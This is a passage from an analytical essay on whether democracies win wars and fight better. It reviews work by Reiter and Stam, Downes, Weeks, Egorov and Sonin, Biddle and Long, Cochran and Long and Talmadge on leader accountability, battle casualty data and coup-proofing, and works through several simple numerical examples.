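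Higher stakes make a doubtful war more attractive. If W is 3 instead of 1, the cautious leader's threshold falls to about 0.52. But if the theory can explain a doubtful war by saying that the stakes must have been high, it is hard to find a war that would count against it. Vietnam is only one case, and Downes does not claim that such circumstances are common.

### Popular wars and winnable wars

One problem is that the theory describes punishment in two ways. In the usual version, voters remove a leader who lost a war. But Reiter and Stam also write that leaders seek public approval when they decide whether to go to war, and that voters punish them mainly for ignoring public opinion at that time. In his essay in Ball and colleagues, Downes argues that these versions conflict. Under the second, a leader who lost a popular war should keep her job, and one who won an unpopular war should lose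 it. The theory would then have to be tested against public opinion before the war rather than the war's outcome.

In 1982, the need for broad cabinet support delayed Israel's invasion of Lebanon but did not prevent it. On 10 May, the cabinet voted 11–7 for an invasion, but Prime Minister Menachem Begin held back because the majority was too slim. On 3 June, gunmen badly wounded Israel's ambassador in London. The cabinet then voted 14–2 for war, and the army attacked on 6 June. In a poll that month, 77 percent of Israelis said the war was definitely justified.

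Reiter counts this case in favour of his theory, and Begin's need for broad support did delay him. But the shooting in London made the war more popular without changing the balance of forces in Lebanon. The army took its objectives and then got stuck there. Reiter also concedes that civilian leaders who know little about military affairs can rely too uncritically on their generals, and he gives Lebanon as the clearest example.

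### Public debate and military advice

Downes examines the two parts of the information mechanism separately. The first is open debate, and one argument for it is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each person has a 60 percent chance of judging a question correctly and they all judge independently, a majority vote among three people will be right about 65 percent of the time, and a majority vote among 101 people about 98 percent.

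But a hundred people judge no better than one if they all rely on the same false report. In August 1964, Congress authorised the president to use force after two reported attacks on an American destroyer in the Gulf of Tonkin, the second of which almost certainly never took place. Before the vote, McNamara told senators that the ship had been on a routine patrol, when it had been collecting intelligence, and denied any connection with South Vietnamese raids on the same coast. Downes finds little evidence in the literature that public debate leads to better decisions about war, and a fair amount that leaders can manipulate that debate. Critics of the 2003 invasion of Iraq have accused the Bush administration of similar manipulation.

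Secrecy is another difficulty for the theory. Reiter accepts that secret planning shuts out useful criticism, but it can also make a surprise attack possible. Downes complains that the theory gives no way to tell whether secrecy will, on balance, raise or lower the chance of victory.

The second part is candid advice from officers, and Johnson's White House fell far short of this ideal too. Drawing on H. R. McMaster's *Dereliction of Duty*, Downes describes how Johnson and McNamara handled the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. In March 1964, the chiefs seriously objected to a report by McNamara, who then told the National Security Council that they supported it. From May of that year, he required them to send their messages to the president through his office. Johnson discussed the war with his inner circle over lunch most Tuesdays, but invited no officer until 1966.

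These officers did not have to fear prison, and Johnson did not have to fear a coup, yet he and McNamara still kept much of the officers' advice out of the decision. Reiter answers that Johnson knew the odds were poor, so the system must have given him an accurate estimate. Downes argues that the estimate made little difference, because a leader who expects a heavy penalty for staying out will start a doubtful war even with perfect information.

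The chiefs also disagreed with each other. The heads of the Air Force and the Marines believed that bombing the North would weaken the insurgency in the South, while the Army's chief thought the insurgency was largely homegrown and that air power could not weaken it. Officers who are free to speak may give a leader several conflicting estimates, and she still has to decide which to believe.

Downes concludes that researchers should study relations between leaders and officers directly instead of inferring them from regime type. Risa Brooks's work on Egypt, which was an autocracy in both 1967 and 1973, supports him. She traces part of the 1967 disaster to bad relations and unclear lines of authority between Nasser and his chief military advisers, and Downes cites her account of the 1973 war as an example of healthier relations. Coup-proofing can also distort the information that army units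 pass to each other, but a ruler can be badly advised even when his army's own reports are good.

### Autocrats who answer to an elite

Jessica Weeks argues that elites as well as voters can hold a leader to account. In *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014), she distinguishes autocrats who answer to an elite, such as senior party officials or military officers, from those with so much personal power that nobody around them can remove them. A party leader whose colleagues can vote him out may have as much to lose from a failed war as a prime minister, so his L in the example is high even though he never faces an election. Weeks finds that some kinds of autocracy are no more reckless about war than democracies.

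This could explain why the Polity score predicts war outcomes only weakly. If it gives similar scores to a ruler who answers to a party committee and one who answers to nobody, the average for autocracies will mix cautious leaders with careless ones. Her distinction is also more closely related to who controls an army than the distinction between democracy and autocracy is, because it depends on whether anybody can refuse or remove the ruler.

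If a leader's own side would punish him for backing down in an international crisis, opponents should take his threats more seriously and be less likely to respond with force. In an earlier article, from 2008, Weeks found that opponents responded with force to threats from most kinds of autocracy about as often as to threats from democracies. However, in later work with Todd Sechser, Downes found that the main data sets used in such studies contain almost no threats, and that results based on them came almost entirely from cases where no threat was made. The same problem may affect both Weeks's result and the older claim that democracies make more credible threats.

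Accountability to an elite does not guarantee caution either. Argentina's military junta under General Galtieri invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, even though defeat evidently could lead to his removal. Britain won, and he lost power soon afterwards. Weeks argues that officers are more inclined than civilians to see force as a normal tool of policy, so a ruler who answers to other officers may have less reason to hold back.

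### How a dictator ends up badly advised

*Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?* (Egorov and Sonin, 2026) models a ruler who deliberately chooses incompetent advisers, even though he stands to lose everything if they fail to warn him. The ruler is either vulnerable or safe, and does not know which. He can choose a burdensome policy that protects him in either case, or one that carries no burden but brings him down if he is vulnerable. To help him decide, he appoints an adviser, who receives a signal about whether the ruler is vulnerable. The adviser's competence is the probability that the signal is correct, from 0.5 (no better than a coin toss) to 1.

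The adviser may secretly sympathise with the opposition. If he sees danger but reports that all is well, the ruler chooses the free policy and may fall, and the adviser can then prosper under the new regime. Lying is risky because a ruler who survives will find out.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why a competent adviser can be dangerous to a ruler. Suppose the ruler is vulnerable half the time, and an adviser who sees danger gets 1 for reporting it, 1.5 if he lies and the ruler falls, and nothing if he lies and the ruler survives. A brilliant adviser, who judges the danger correctly 95 percent of the time, expects 0.95 × 1.5 = 1.43 from lying, so he betrays the ruler. A dull one, who is right only 55 percent of the time, expects 0.55 × 1.5 = 0.83 and stays loyal because he is too unsure of his judgement to risk lying. But he also misses the danger 45 percent of the time.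 With these numbers, the dull adviser is safer only if more than about 42 percent of brilliant advisers would betray the ruler.

Repression makes this worse over time. A ruler who represses his opponents faces fewer challenges, but if one of them overthrows him, the new ruler is more likely to have him killed, because a repressive former dictator would be dangerous if he returned to power. With more to lose, the ruler cares more about loyalty and less about competence, so he makes worse decisions, even when nobody has a motive to betray him. Egorov and Sonin call the result an "informational bubble". They stress that their theory is about bad decisions in general, and that the failed wars they cite involved advisers who did not warn the ruler, not treason.

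This differs from the earlier example, where the leader with the most to lose gained the most from honest advice, because the advisers there had nothing to gain from the leader's fall. An elected leader who loses office usually returns to private life, and her generals usually keep their jobs under her successor, so she has much less reason to fear a clever general. A leader would also have no such reason to prefer a dull AI adviser if it had no prospects under a new regime, though it could still flatter. McMahon and Slantchev's ruler, by contrast, appoints the most competent general and limits his resources.

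Egorov and Sonin's account of Russia fits the model. During his quarter of a century in power, Putin relied more and more on old personal connections, and appointed as many as seven of his former bodyguards to senior government posts. Before the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, he ignored military and foreign policy experts who did not fully support the war. Egorov and Sonin acknowledge that much of the evidence about how he decided to invade is anecdotal. Their other examples include Nicholas II entering the First World War, Hitler attacking the Soviet Union and Saddam Hussein invading Kuwait.

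They chose these cases because each ended in disaster, so the cases don't show how often repressive rulers blunder. The statistical studies they cite are more systematic. Autocrats tend to pursue worse policies towards the end of their time in power, and comparisons of countries before and after a leader's unexpected death suggest that individual leaders do the most harm where nothing constrains them. But the second finding is about economic growth, so it is only indirectly relevant to war.

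Egorov and Sonin also discuss the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which an elected government started after badly underestimating what would follow. They point out that the war did not threaten the stability of the United States as other wars threatened the regimes of Galtieri, Saddam and Putin. The mistake had milder consequences for the leaders, but it shows that a government can misjudge a war even when its leader is not a dictator who fears his advisers.

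## Do the soldiers of democracies fight better?

To find out whether democracies have better armies, and not only more careful leaders, researchers have studied individual battles.

### Why battles are a cleaner test

There are far more battles than wars, so studying battles gives a statistical test more cases. Biddle and Long add that a determined state can win a war with a poor army, but it needs an effective one to succeed in battle. The cost of a battle matters as well as its result. In Cochran and Long's example, China won the campaign for Lang Son in its 1979 war with Vietnam, but the Vietnamese fought so well that China decided not to continue to Hanoi.

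Studying battles does not entirely remove the selection effect. A government that picks its wars carefully will tend to pick those in which its troops have better equipment or greater numbers, and they will have these advantages in battle too. Even a state under attack has some choice, since it can give in instead of resisting. A study of battles therefore has to control for numbers and weapons.

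### Initiative, leadership and the willingness to die

Reiter and Stam (1998), in *Democracy and Battlefield Military Effectiveness*, tested two ideas about why democratic armies might fight better: that individual soldiers fight harder because citizens regard a democratic government as legitimate, and that democratic armies work better as organisations. Their data on major battles from 1800 to 1982 came from the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization, the private firm that also compiled CDB90.

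Democratic armies had slightly better logistics, substantially better initiative and superior leadership. All three advantages shrank as wars went on. Reiter and Stam concluded that soldiers are no more willing to die for a democratic government than for any other, and that the advantage comes from democratic culture, which encourages people to act on their own judgement. A lieutenant who finds a bridge destroyed, for example, might look for a ford instead of waiting for new orders. An army with many such lieutenants can use fast, flexible strategies that would be too risky if its junior officers waited for instructions.

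Some of the advantages that writers credit to democracies do not depend on how well their soldiers fight. For example, democracies tend to treat prisoners leniently, so enemy troops may surrender sooner, which would make battles easier for the democracy.

It is not clear why the advantages shrink. The best junior leaders may die early in a war, or the enemy may learn from its defeats and start promoting officers who win.

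The bigger problem is that qualities like initiative can't be counted. The firm's staff rated them by judgement, and they knew how each battle had ended. A historian who knows that an army won is likely to describe it as well led, so some of the link between democracy and leadership could come from the link between democracy and victory.

Desch offered nationalism as a rival explanation. Reiter and Stam accepted that nationalism raises morale but denied that it produces better leaders or more initiative. Desch replied that the French army, whose transformation many scholars credit to the democratic revolution of 1789, owed part of its strength to the old monarchy and kept that strength after Napoleon had ended French democracy. Prussia and Spain, which were highly nationalistic but not democratic, then adopted many of the same tactics and helped defeat him. Desch supported his argument only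 with examples, but Reiter and Stam had not tested nationalism either.

### Biddle and Long's three models

Biddle and Long asked whether democracy was a proxy for other traits that make armies effective. They used a corrected version of CDB90 with 381 battles since 1900, 223 of which had all the data they needed. They modeled the logarithm of the attacker's loss-exchange ratio, so a negative coefficient means that a variable helps the attacker.

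They measured several traits as the attacker's share of the two sides' total, so an attacker with 30,000 of the 50,000 troops in a battle has a share of 0.6. They did the same with Polity's ten-point democracy score and with each country's average years of schooling, their measure of human capital, the skills that recruits bring with them. They also controlled for tanks, artillery pieces and ground-attack sorties per soldier.

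The study measured relations between government and army by recording which side had had more coups in the five years before the war, since a single year would have made many coup-prone states look calm. It used coups to capture only extreme conflict, because some friction between politicians and officers is normal and may even improve decisions. The count misses rulers whose coup-proofing prevented coups.

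Culture was the hardest trait to measure. Biddle and Long grouped countries by their most common religion and created variables for pairings such as a Jewish attacker against a Muslim defender. They called religion "an extremely crude proxy" for culture but used it because it is easy to check and leaves no room for the coder's opinion.

| | Democracy and material controls only | Schooling and coups added | Religion added as well |
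|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's share of democracy points | −0.224* | −0.107 | +0.362** |
| Attacker's share of schooling | | −0.142 | −1.126* |
| Attacker had more coups | | +0.531** | +0.399* |
| Defender had more coups | | −0.294* | −0.148 |
| Variation explained | 4% | 8% | 42% |

(One asterisk marks an estimate that is significant at the 5 percent level, two at the 1 percent level.)

If the logarithms are natural, the first model implies that an attacker with all the democracy points loses about 20 percent fewer soldiers per enemy casualty than an attacker with none. In the model with every variable, it loses about 44 percent more. An attacker with more recent coups than the defender loses about 49 percent more than one with the same number. If the attacker's people average nine years of schooling and the defender's average three, the attacker loses about 25 percent fewer than it would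 if schooling were equal.

Numbers and weapons made surprisingly little difference. Artillery was the only material variable that was significant in any model, and it helped the defender in the full model. Larger attacking forces had slightly worse exchange ratios, although this could be due to chance.

The share of democracy points is an odd measure. Against a defender with no points, an attacker with one point and an attacker with ten both have a share of 1. If neither side has any points, the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. If battles between two outright dictatorships were dropped for this reason, the sample leans towards battles with at least one somewhat democratic side.

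The 223 battles are also fewer independent tests than they seem. Biddle and Long used prewar figures for each country's democracy score, schooling and coups, so every American attack on Japanese forces in the Second World War has the same values for these variables. Fifty such attacks reveal a lot about American and Japanese troops but little about democracies in general. The robust standard errors do not by themselves correct for this, so the results are probably less certain than the reported significance levels suggest.

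### What the religion variables pick up

Adding schooling and coups raised the share of variation explained only from 4 to 8 percent. The religion variables accounted for the rest of the increase, and much of that came from two of them. One covers Protestant or Catholic attackers against Buddhist, Confucian or Shinto defenders, which in practice means American attacks on Japanese and North Korean forces between 1943 and 1951. The other covers Jewish attackers against Muslim defenders, which means Israel's attacks on Arab forces between 1948 and 1982.

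These variables may therefore have more to do with the United States and Israel than with religion. Both countries are democracies and had very good exchange ratios in these battles. Once the model includes a separate variable for each of them, the coefficient on democracy no longer reflects their performance and depends on the remaining battles. Its change of sign means that in those battles, more democratic attackers did worse than less democratic ones with similar schooling and coups, but this does not show that democracy harms armies.

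Biddle and Long say that some trait of these states matters a great deal but that it may not be culture. The quality of their weapons is one candidate. CDB90 records how many tanks and aircraft took part but little about their quality. The controls omit naval guns, which were important in the Pacific.

The table may also contain a misprint. The coefficient for battles between two Protestant or Catholic countries is −0.912, more than five times its standard error, yet the table does not mark it as significant. Biddle and Long also write that, for a Protestant or Catholic attacker, the difference between facing a defender of the same religion and facing a Buddhist, Confucian or Shinto one is more than five times the effect of democracy in the first model. The printed coefficients give a difference of only 0.27, compared with 0.224 for democracy. A coefficient much closer to zero would better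 fit both the text and the missing asterisks.

### Does democracy cause these traits?

The change of sign has two possible explanations. Democracy may cause better schooling and calmer relations with the army, which make armies effective, or democracies may simply be countries that already had these advantages. Biddle and Long do not choose between these explanations because their data cannot show which came first.

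Their coefficients do show how much depends on the answer. In this kind of regression, the total effect of democracy equals its direct effect plus the part that it shares with the added variables:

−0.224 = 0.362 − 0.586

If democracy causes all the traits, the whole −0.586 counts toward its overall effect, which is then the helpful −0.224 of the first model. If it causes none of them, its overall effect is the harmful 0.362. Democracy would have to account for about 62 percent of the −0.586 for its overall effect to be zero.

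Much of the shared part is hard to credit to democracy. Schooling and coups together account for about 0.12 of it and religion for the other 0.47, though this split could change if the variables were added in a different order. An elected government can build schools and keep its officers out of politics, but it does not decide whether a country is mainly Catholic or Buddhist. Biddle and Long note that most research on culture and democracy treats culture as the cause. If the religion variables stand for something else, such as better weapons, democracy might deserve some of the credit.

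Some scholars argue that democracies invest more in education and suffer less political violence, while Desch argued that wealth and harmony with the army come first and make democracy possible. Both could be partly right, and the direction of causation may differ between schooling and coups.

Looking at the traits directly may be enough to judge a particular country. The correlation between democracy and schooling in these battles is only about 0.5, so there are many exceptions. Biddle and Long list India, Brazil and interwar France among the democracies that lacked some of the usual advantages, and Nazi Germany and North Vietnam among the autocracies that had some of them. Judging by regime type alone, one would have expected France to outfight Germany in 1940.

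### Errors in the battle data

All of these results depend on CDB90, which still contained errors after the Army's corrections of the 1980s. In 1997 the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that advises the Pentagon, found that 48 of CDB90's 419 entries for the twentieth century were duplicates, because the compilers had recorded a battle once for the whole force and again for the units within it. Biddle and Long removed the duplicates, which is how they arrived at 381 battles.

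Desch considered errors like these a reason to distrust findings from the data. Biddle and Long answered that random errors make real effects harder to find but do not create false ones. If they are right, the errors are more reason to doubt a finding of no effect than a significant one.

This defence works better for casualties than for the other variables. Random errors in counts of tanks or troops tend to push their estimated effects towards zero, which may partly explain why numbers and weapons seemed to matter so little. Desch and, in a separate study, Rotte and Schmidt found that numbers mattered more, although they counted only wins and losses and included more than 200 battles from before 1900.

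The defence also assumes that the errors are unrelated to regime type, which may be false. Suppose the compilers took American and Israeli losses from official records but relied on the two countries' own estimates of enemy losses. If those estimates were too high, the two democracies would seem to have fought better than they did.

The choice of battles is also a concern. According to Cochran and Long, the 381 battles come from only 18 of the 46 interstate wars of the twentieth century, and 85 percent of them involve the United States, Israel or Germany. Only one is from the Vietnam War, and its record is incomplete. The compilers left no list of sources for individual figures, so nobody can retrace their work.

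### Cochran and Long's new casualty data

Cochran and Long built their data set to fix these problems. The standard records of wars list each country's total casualties but not who inflicted them, so they don't show, for example, how many of Germany's losses in the Second World War were due to the British. For wars with more than two participants, Cochran and Long collected casualty figures battle by battle from two large reference works and dozens of other books, most of them from university presses. They then combined the battles into a casualty ratio for each country in each war, giving more weight to battles with more casualties. In the Six-Day War of 1967, for example, the battle of Rafah, with 2,500 dead, counts for far more than Ammunition Hill, with 106.

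The new ratios capture differences that a list of winners leaves out. The United States won the Gulf War with a ratio below 0.03, while the Soviet Union won the Winter War against Finland with a ratio above 5. The War of Attrition ended in a draw, but Israel's ratio was 0.07 and Egypt's was 13.

The ratio can still mislead. In the most lopsided battle in the data, British ships destroyed the French fleet at Mers el-Kébir in 1940 and lost 2 men, while at least 1,297 French sailors died. The French ships were in harbour and their government had just signed an armistice with Germany, so the battle is poor evidence of how well French sailors fought.

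Cochran and Long then repeated the models of Reiter and Stam and of Downes with exchange ratios instead of victory as the outcome. Democracy had no significant effect in any of them, whether or not they included draws, treated states that joined a war late as a separate group or allowed for a curved relationship with the Polity score. Cochran and Long concluded that democracies have no edge over other states on the battlefield.

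The estimates support a more cautious conclusion, because the test could easily miss an advantage of 20 percent, the size Biddle and Long found in their first model. In a draft of the article, the model based on Reiter and Stam's covers 161 cases. The coefficient for each Polity point is −0.01 for states that started a war and −0.02 for their targets, both with a standard error of 0.02. Over the 20 points between a full autocracy and a full democracy, and again assuming natural logarithms, democracies lost about 18 percent fewer soldiers per enemy casualty when they started the war and 33 percent fewer when they were the target. For states that started wars, however, the true figure could be anywhere from about 60 percent fewer to 80 percent more.

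The models also control for the quality of a state's troops, which was strongly related to better ratios. Researchers sometimes measure quality by military spending per soldier. If democracies get better troops because they spend more on each soldier, this control removes part of the advantage the test is meant to detect.

In the same 161 cases, democratic targets were still significantly more likely to win their wars. Allies, resources or persistence may explain these victories better than skill in battle, but the exchange ratios are too uncertain to rule skill out. Cochran and Long's models leave out schooling and coups, so they do not test Biddle and Long's finding that coup-prone attackers did worse. That finding held with and without the religion variables.

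## How coup-proofing weakens an army

Biddle and Long's regressions linked recent coups to worse exchange ratios, but counting coups doesn't show how a ruler who fears them changes his army. Talmadge (2016), in *Different Threats, Different Militaries*, addresses this by comparing armies in four areas that almost every army has to manage itself: promotion, training, command and information. In each area, the practices that help win a war between regular armies differ from those that help prevent a coup.

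| | Practices that suit war | Practices that prevent coups |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion | Officers rise by performing well in battle or training, and poor ones lose their commands | Officers rise through loyalty, family or sect, and successful ones may lose their commands |
| Training | Frequent and realistic, in small and large units | Rare and small in scale, often without live ammunition |
| Command | Field commanders take many decisions, and each unit has one superior | Headquarters decides almost everything, and chains of command overlap or bypass each other |
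| Information | Officers share reports with superiors and with neighbouring units | Officers may not confer freely, informers watch them, and bad news travels badly |

Few armies fit either column exactly. Talmadge places North Vietnam, Israel and the United States near the war column. Her examples of coup prevention are Iraq for much of Saddam Hussein's rule, Argentina under military rule from 1976 to 1983, and the Soviet Union from 1937 to 1941.

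The practices that prepare an army for war conflict with those that prevent coups because a coup is a small military operation. Like a battle, it needs able officers whom soldiers will follow and units that can move together at short notice without asking permission. Talmadge argues that rulers who face both a foreign enemy and a risk of coups almost always guard against the coup, since a coup can succeed in hours while rebellions and foreign wars usually leave time to react. A strong ruling party lowers the risk of a coup, so its leaders are free to choose the practices that suit war.

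### Promotion, purges and rotation

Talmadge argues that rulers who fear coups remove some officers because they are good at their jobs. An officer who wins battles earns the admiration of his troops and colleagues, who might then follow him against the ruler.

Her main evidence comes from South Vietnam, the American-backed state that fought the communist North until 1975. In 1957 the head of the American advisory mission reported that officers who did their jobs efficiently were being moved to other duties. After the 1963 coup, which many believed Washington had endorsed, the new leaders also distrusted officers with close ties to the Americans, even though these officers were often among the most competent. General Tran Van Don later said that President Thieu kept good men out of senior commands because he feared they would overthrow him.

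Much of this testimony comes from American advisers and from South Vietnamese leaders speaking after the defeat, and both groups had reason to blame appointments made by others. But their complaints span more than a decade and several governments, so a few personal grudges are unlikely to explain them.

The harm from bad appointments goes beyond the battles that bad generals lose. A captain who sees successful colleagues removed from command has good reason not to stand out, so officers who keep their posts also show less initiative.

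A purge breaks up any group of officers that might be plotting, but it also destroys experience that took decades to build. Stalin's purge of the Soviet high command is the best-known case. When Nazi Germany later became a greater danger to him than his own generals, he moved towards the war practices, and the army improved somewhat, partly because of Allied aid. Purges can also provoke coups, because an officer who expects arrest has little to lose by plotting. Philip Roessler, whose work McMahon and Slantchev discuss, describes such a spiral in sub-Saharan Africa, where a ruler's precautions frighten the people he suspects and make them more likely to turn violent.

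Frequent rotation is a milder measure that keeps commanders from building a following in their units. Ngo Dinh Diem, who led South Vietnam until the 1963 coup, often rotated commanders, and so did Thieu later. As a result, according to an American army history that Talmadge quotes, commanders never gained the full support of their troops. A newly arrived commander also does not know which of his company leaders can manage a difficult night attack.

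### Recruitment by family and sect

A ruler can also fill important posts with people who would lose everything if he fell, which makes them hard to recruit into a plot. Quinlivan calls such a group a "community of trust". In Iraq it included Saddam's own tribe, in Syria the Alawite religious minority, and in Saudi Arabia the royal family. Members of the security services who have tortured or killed for the regime have even more reason to stay loyal, because they cannot safely change sides.

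These groups are often too small to man an army. Alawites made up about 12 percent of Syria's population, and men aged 20 to 39 made up 11.4 percent of Syrians. Even if every Alawite man of that age joined the security forces, there would be only about 14 for every 1,000 Syrians, or about 18 if the age limit were raised to 49. The United States has slightly more than 2 police officers per 1,000 people, but Quinlivan estimates, based on Northern Ireland, that a country in serious internal conflict may need as many as 20. The Alawites could therefore barely police Syria alone, and would have nobody left to defend the border.

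Field armies need even more people. Quinlivan calculates that a community needs more than 70,000 members to supply the 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers of one division, even if every man in his twenties and thirties serves. Saddam's tribe made up about 0.1 percent of Iraqis, so Iraq would have needed more than 70 million people for the tribe to fill one division. When Iraq began expanding its Republican Guard, the ruler's elite force, in 1987, it had to recruit from many communities and select for ability as well as loyalty.

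Choosing commanders from a small group has little effect on an army's size, since it needs few generals, but it leaves fewer talented candidates. If talent is spread evenly, a group with 12 percent of the population will contain about one of the country's ten best generals.

### Training

Exercises teach soldiers skills they could use against the government. They also give officers an excuse to move tanks and ammunition, so a ruler who fears a coup may ban live firing, limit the number of units that train together and keep exercises away from the capital.

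In the first half of 1969, 66 percent of South Vietnam's manoeuvre battalions did no training. Another 15 percent trained for ten days or less, and only 4 percent for a month or more. Three years earlier, the American command had proposed a six-week refresher course for every infantry battalion, but only a few took it. The country had the facilities, and the Americans were pressing for their use. These figures alone do not prove that fear of coups was the cause, since battalions at war may have had no time to train. But generals said after the war that the army sent unwanted commanders to run its schools, as "a sort of elegant exile", which suggests that its leaders did not value training much.

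Quinlivan disagrees with Talmadge on this point. He lists fostering technical skill as an element of coup-proofing, because a skilled officer knows how much force a coup requires. If a presidential guard stands in the way, the officer will want several units on his side, and every extra conspirator could give the plot away. If each conspirator has a 5 percent chance of leaking the plot, a group of five keeps it secret 77 percent of the time and a group of twenty 36 percent.

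Talmadge answers that rulers who fear coups usually hold their armies' skills down. Even a good guard might not beat an effective professional army, so few rulers rely on it alone. Both accounts could be right about different rulers. Skill deters plotters when the guard is strong enough to force them to recruit widely, but it endangers a ruler whose guard is weak. Quinlivan also means skill in a narrow technical sense, the kind an officer can learn at a good staff college without ever practising an attack with the units he would need.

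### Command

A ruler who fears his officers keeps decisions at the top, so no field commander can order a large force to move on his own authority. Diem set up a personal chain of command from his palace to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. He and Thieu also kept separate chains for the airborne troops, the marines and the rangers, so that if one force rebelled, the palace could still call on the others.

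The same arrangement makes it hard for the forces to help each other in battle. Suppose a battalion needs fire from guns under another chain of command. Its request goes up three levels to a common headquarters and down three more to the guns, and each step takes ten minutes. The shells arrive an hour after the request, and the enemy may have moved by then. If the two units could talk directly, the request might take five minutes.

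Overlapping chains of command can also leave officers with contradictory orders. An army organised for war normally gives each soldier one commander, but South Vietnamese commanders often received orders from several military and civilian authorities. A commander whose orders conflict has to ask which one to follow, or do nothing until somebody decides. Talmadge notes that officers remained passive long after Diem had gone.

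### Informers and political officers

Officers who meet to compare reports from the front could also be planning a coup, so a ruler may forbid even informal contact between them, as Thieu did. Under Diem, the Can Lao, a secret party led by his brother, placed informers in the defence ministry and on generals' staffs, and some generals hesitated to plan real operations with their own staffs.

Reports to superiors also become less accurate when officers fear punishment for bad news. If each of three levels of command halves the losses reported to it before passing the number up, the ruler will be told that a battalion that lost 200 men lost 25, and may send it into another attack.

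Political officers are loyalists the regime places in ordinary units to look for disloyalty. They report to the regime, often through the ruling party, and not to the unit's commander. Matthews (2022), in *Don’t turn around, der Kommissar’s in town*, studied dictatorships between 1950 and 2010 and found strong evidence that political officers prevent coup attempts but do little to stop a coup already under way. They are scattered across the army and usually have no troops of their own, so plotters they fail to detect can easily isolate them. Mozambique introduced them in 1978, three years after a failed coup, and then went more than forty years without another attempt.

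A political officer who only watches probably does an army little harm beyond discouraging some frank conversation. If he can also overrule the commander, the soldiers have two superiors. Whether political control weakens an army also depends on its purpose. Talmadge points out that politicians interfered heavily in both the North and South Vietnamese armies, yet North Vietnam promoted and trained its soldiers for war.

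### Counterbalancing

Counterbalancing makes a coup harder because plotters have to defeat or win over a second force. According to Quinlivan, these forces are often good because they get better weapons and pay, and their soldiers serve longer and train more. The harm comes from how the ruler uses them.

Coup-proofing may put an army's best weapons in the wrong place. Just before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. The Egyptians gave theirs to the brigades that would lead the attack across the Suez Canal. The Syrians gave theirs to two armoured divisions and the Republican Guards, and made the first assault with three infantry divisions that had surprise and a carefully prepared plan but older equipment. On the third day, two Guard battalions attacked alone in a battle between whole divisions, and the Guards seem to have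 lost much of their T-62 force there.

Syria's choice also had an ordinary military explanation. Its commanders wanted the strong divisions ready to exploit a breakthrough, and many armies hold back tanks for that purpose. But when Syria bought the newer T-72 after 1973 and 1982, units near Damascus again received the better tanks first and passed their older ones on to the troops facing Israel. The practice is not inevitable, since Saudi Arabia also keeps a parallel force but routinely gives its frontline troops its best equipment.

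Coup-proofing also leads to poor coordination. General Nizar al-Khazraji, Iraq's chief of staff in 1990, said that the Republican Guard had invaded Kuwait without his knowledge. He may have wanted to distance himself from the invasion, but if his account is true, Iraq started the war without involving the officer responsible for war planning.

The guard can also become a threat to the ruler. Syria's Defence Companies, led by President Hafez al-Asad's brother Rifaat, existed to protect the president. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to replace him. Other elite units moved into Damascus in February 1984 and confronted the Defence Companies for weeks until Rifaat backed down. Counterbalancing worked, since no single force could seize power, but some of Syria's best troops spent those weeks in the capital guarding against each other.

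An army may also strike before its new rival force is ready. *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025) treats this danger of retaliation as the main puzzle in explaining how dictators manage to split their forces. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) studied the Middle East and North Africa and found that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether the plotters are senior generals or lower-ranking combat officers, who have different opportunities to organise one. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, which covers the same region from 1950 to 2013, argues that sophisticated coup-proofing delays a coup without removing the underlying risk. If so, the army stays weaker for as long as the ruler holds power.

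Powell (2017) argues that relying on parallel forces to prevent civil conflict fails most badly when the ruler is reluctant to send them away from the capital. The same should hold in a foreign war, because a division that has to guard the palace cannot help at the border, however well it fights.

### Why combined-arms fighting suffers most

Combined-arms fighting means using infantry, tanks, artillery and aircraft together so that each covers the others' weaknesses. Suppose an army attacks a village that the enemy holds with anti-tank missiles and machine guns. Tanks alone would lose to the missiles, and infantry alone would lose to the machine guns. So artillery shells the village to keep the missile crews under cover, infantry advances behind the shelling and clears them out, and tanks then destroy the machine guns. The shelling has to stop at the right time, because the defenders return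 to their weapons if it stops too early and it hits the attackers if it stops too late.

Every practice described above damages some part of this operation. The gunners and the infantry have never trained together, because large exercises are dangerous to the ruler. They may also belong to separate chains of command. An officer who sees that the infantry is late may need permission from headquarters to prolong the shelling, and the officer there may have got his post through a family connection.

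Coup-proofing also does more damage when an operation depends on several units. If an attack succeeds only when each of five units does its part, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of doing so, the attack succeeds 59 percent of the time. If coup-proofing lowers each unit's chance to 70 percent, the attack succeeds only 17 percent of the time. The same decline would lower the chance of success by just 20 percentage points for a single unit holding a trench. This calculation assumes that any unit's failure dooms the attack. In an army where officers may improvise, a neighbouring unit can often make up for a mistake. Restricting initiative and contact between units therefore causes more failures and removes the means of repairing them.

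Quinlivan thinks a coup-proofed army's operations can still succeed if the army plans them carefully, trusted commanders lead them, and events move slowly enough for its communications to keep up. Holding a fortified line may meet these conditions, but a fast battle in which the plan breaks down early does not.

### Choosing between a loyal and a competent general

All these practices make the ruler safer from his officers but weaken his army. A simple example shows when this trade benefits him.

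Suppose he must choose between two generals. The competent one would win a war with probability 0.8, but there is a 15 percent chance that he will seize power. The loyal one would win with probability 0.5, and his coup risk is only 2 percent. The ruler survives if there is no coup and he does not lose a war. If w is the chance that a war breaks out, he survives with probability

0.85 × (1 − 0.2w) with the competent general, and

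0.98 × (1 − 0.5w) with the loyal one.

The two are equal when w = 0.13 / 0.32, or about 0.41. Below that he does better with the loyal general.

| Chance of war | Ruler survives, competent general | Ruler survives, loyal general | Country loses a war, competent general | Country loses a war, loyal general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 98% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% | 82% | 88% | 4% | 10% |
| 41% | 78% | 78% | 8% | 20% |
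| 70% | 73% | 64% | 14% | 35% |
| 100% | 68% | 49% | 20% | 50% |

At a 20 percent chance of war, the loyal general raises the ruler's chance of survival from 82 to 88 percent and more than doubles the country's chance of defeat. The choice is rational for him and bad for the country. (A machine as able as the competent general, but unable to plot, would spare him the choice.)

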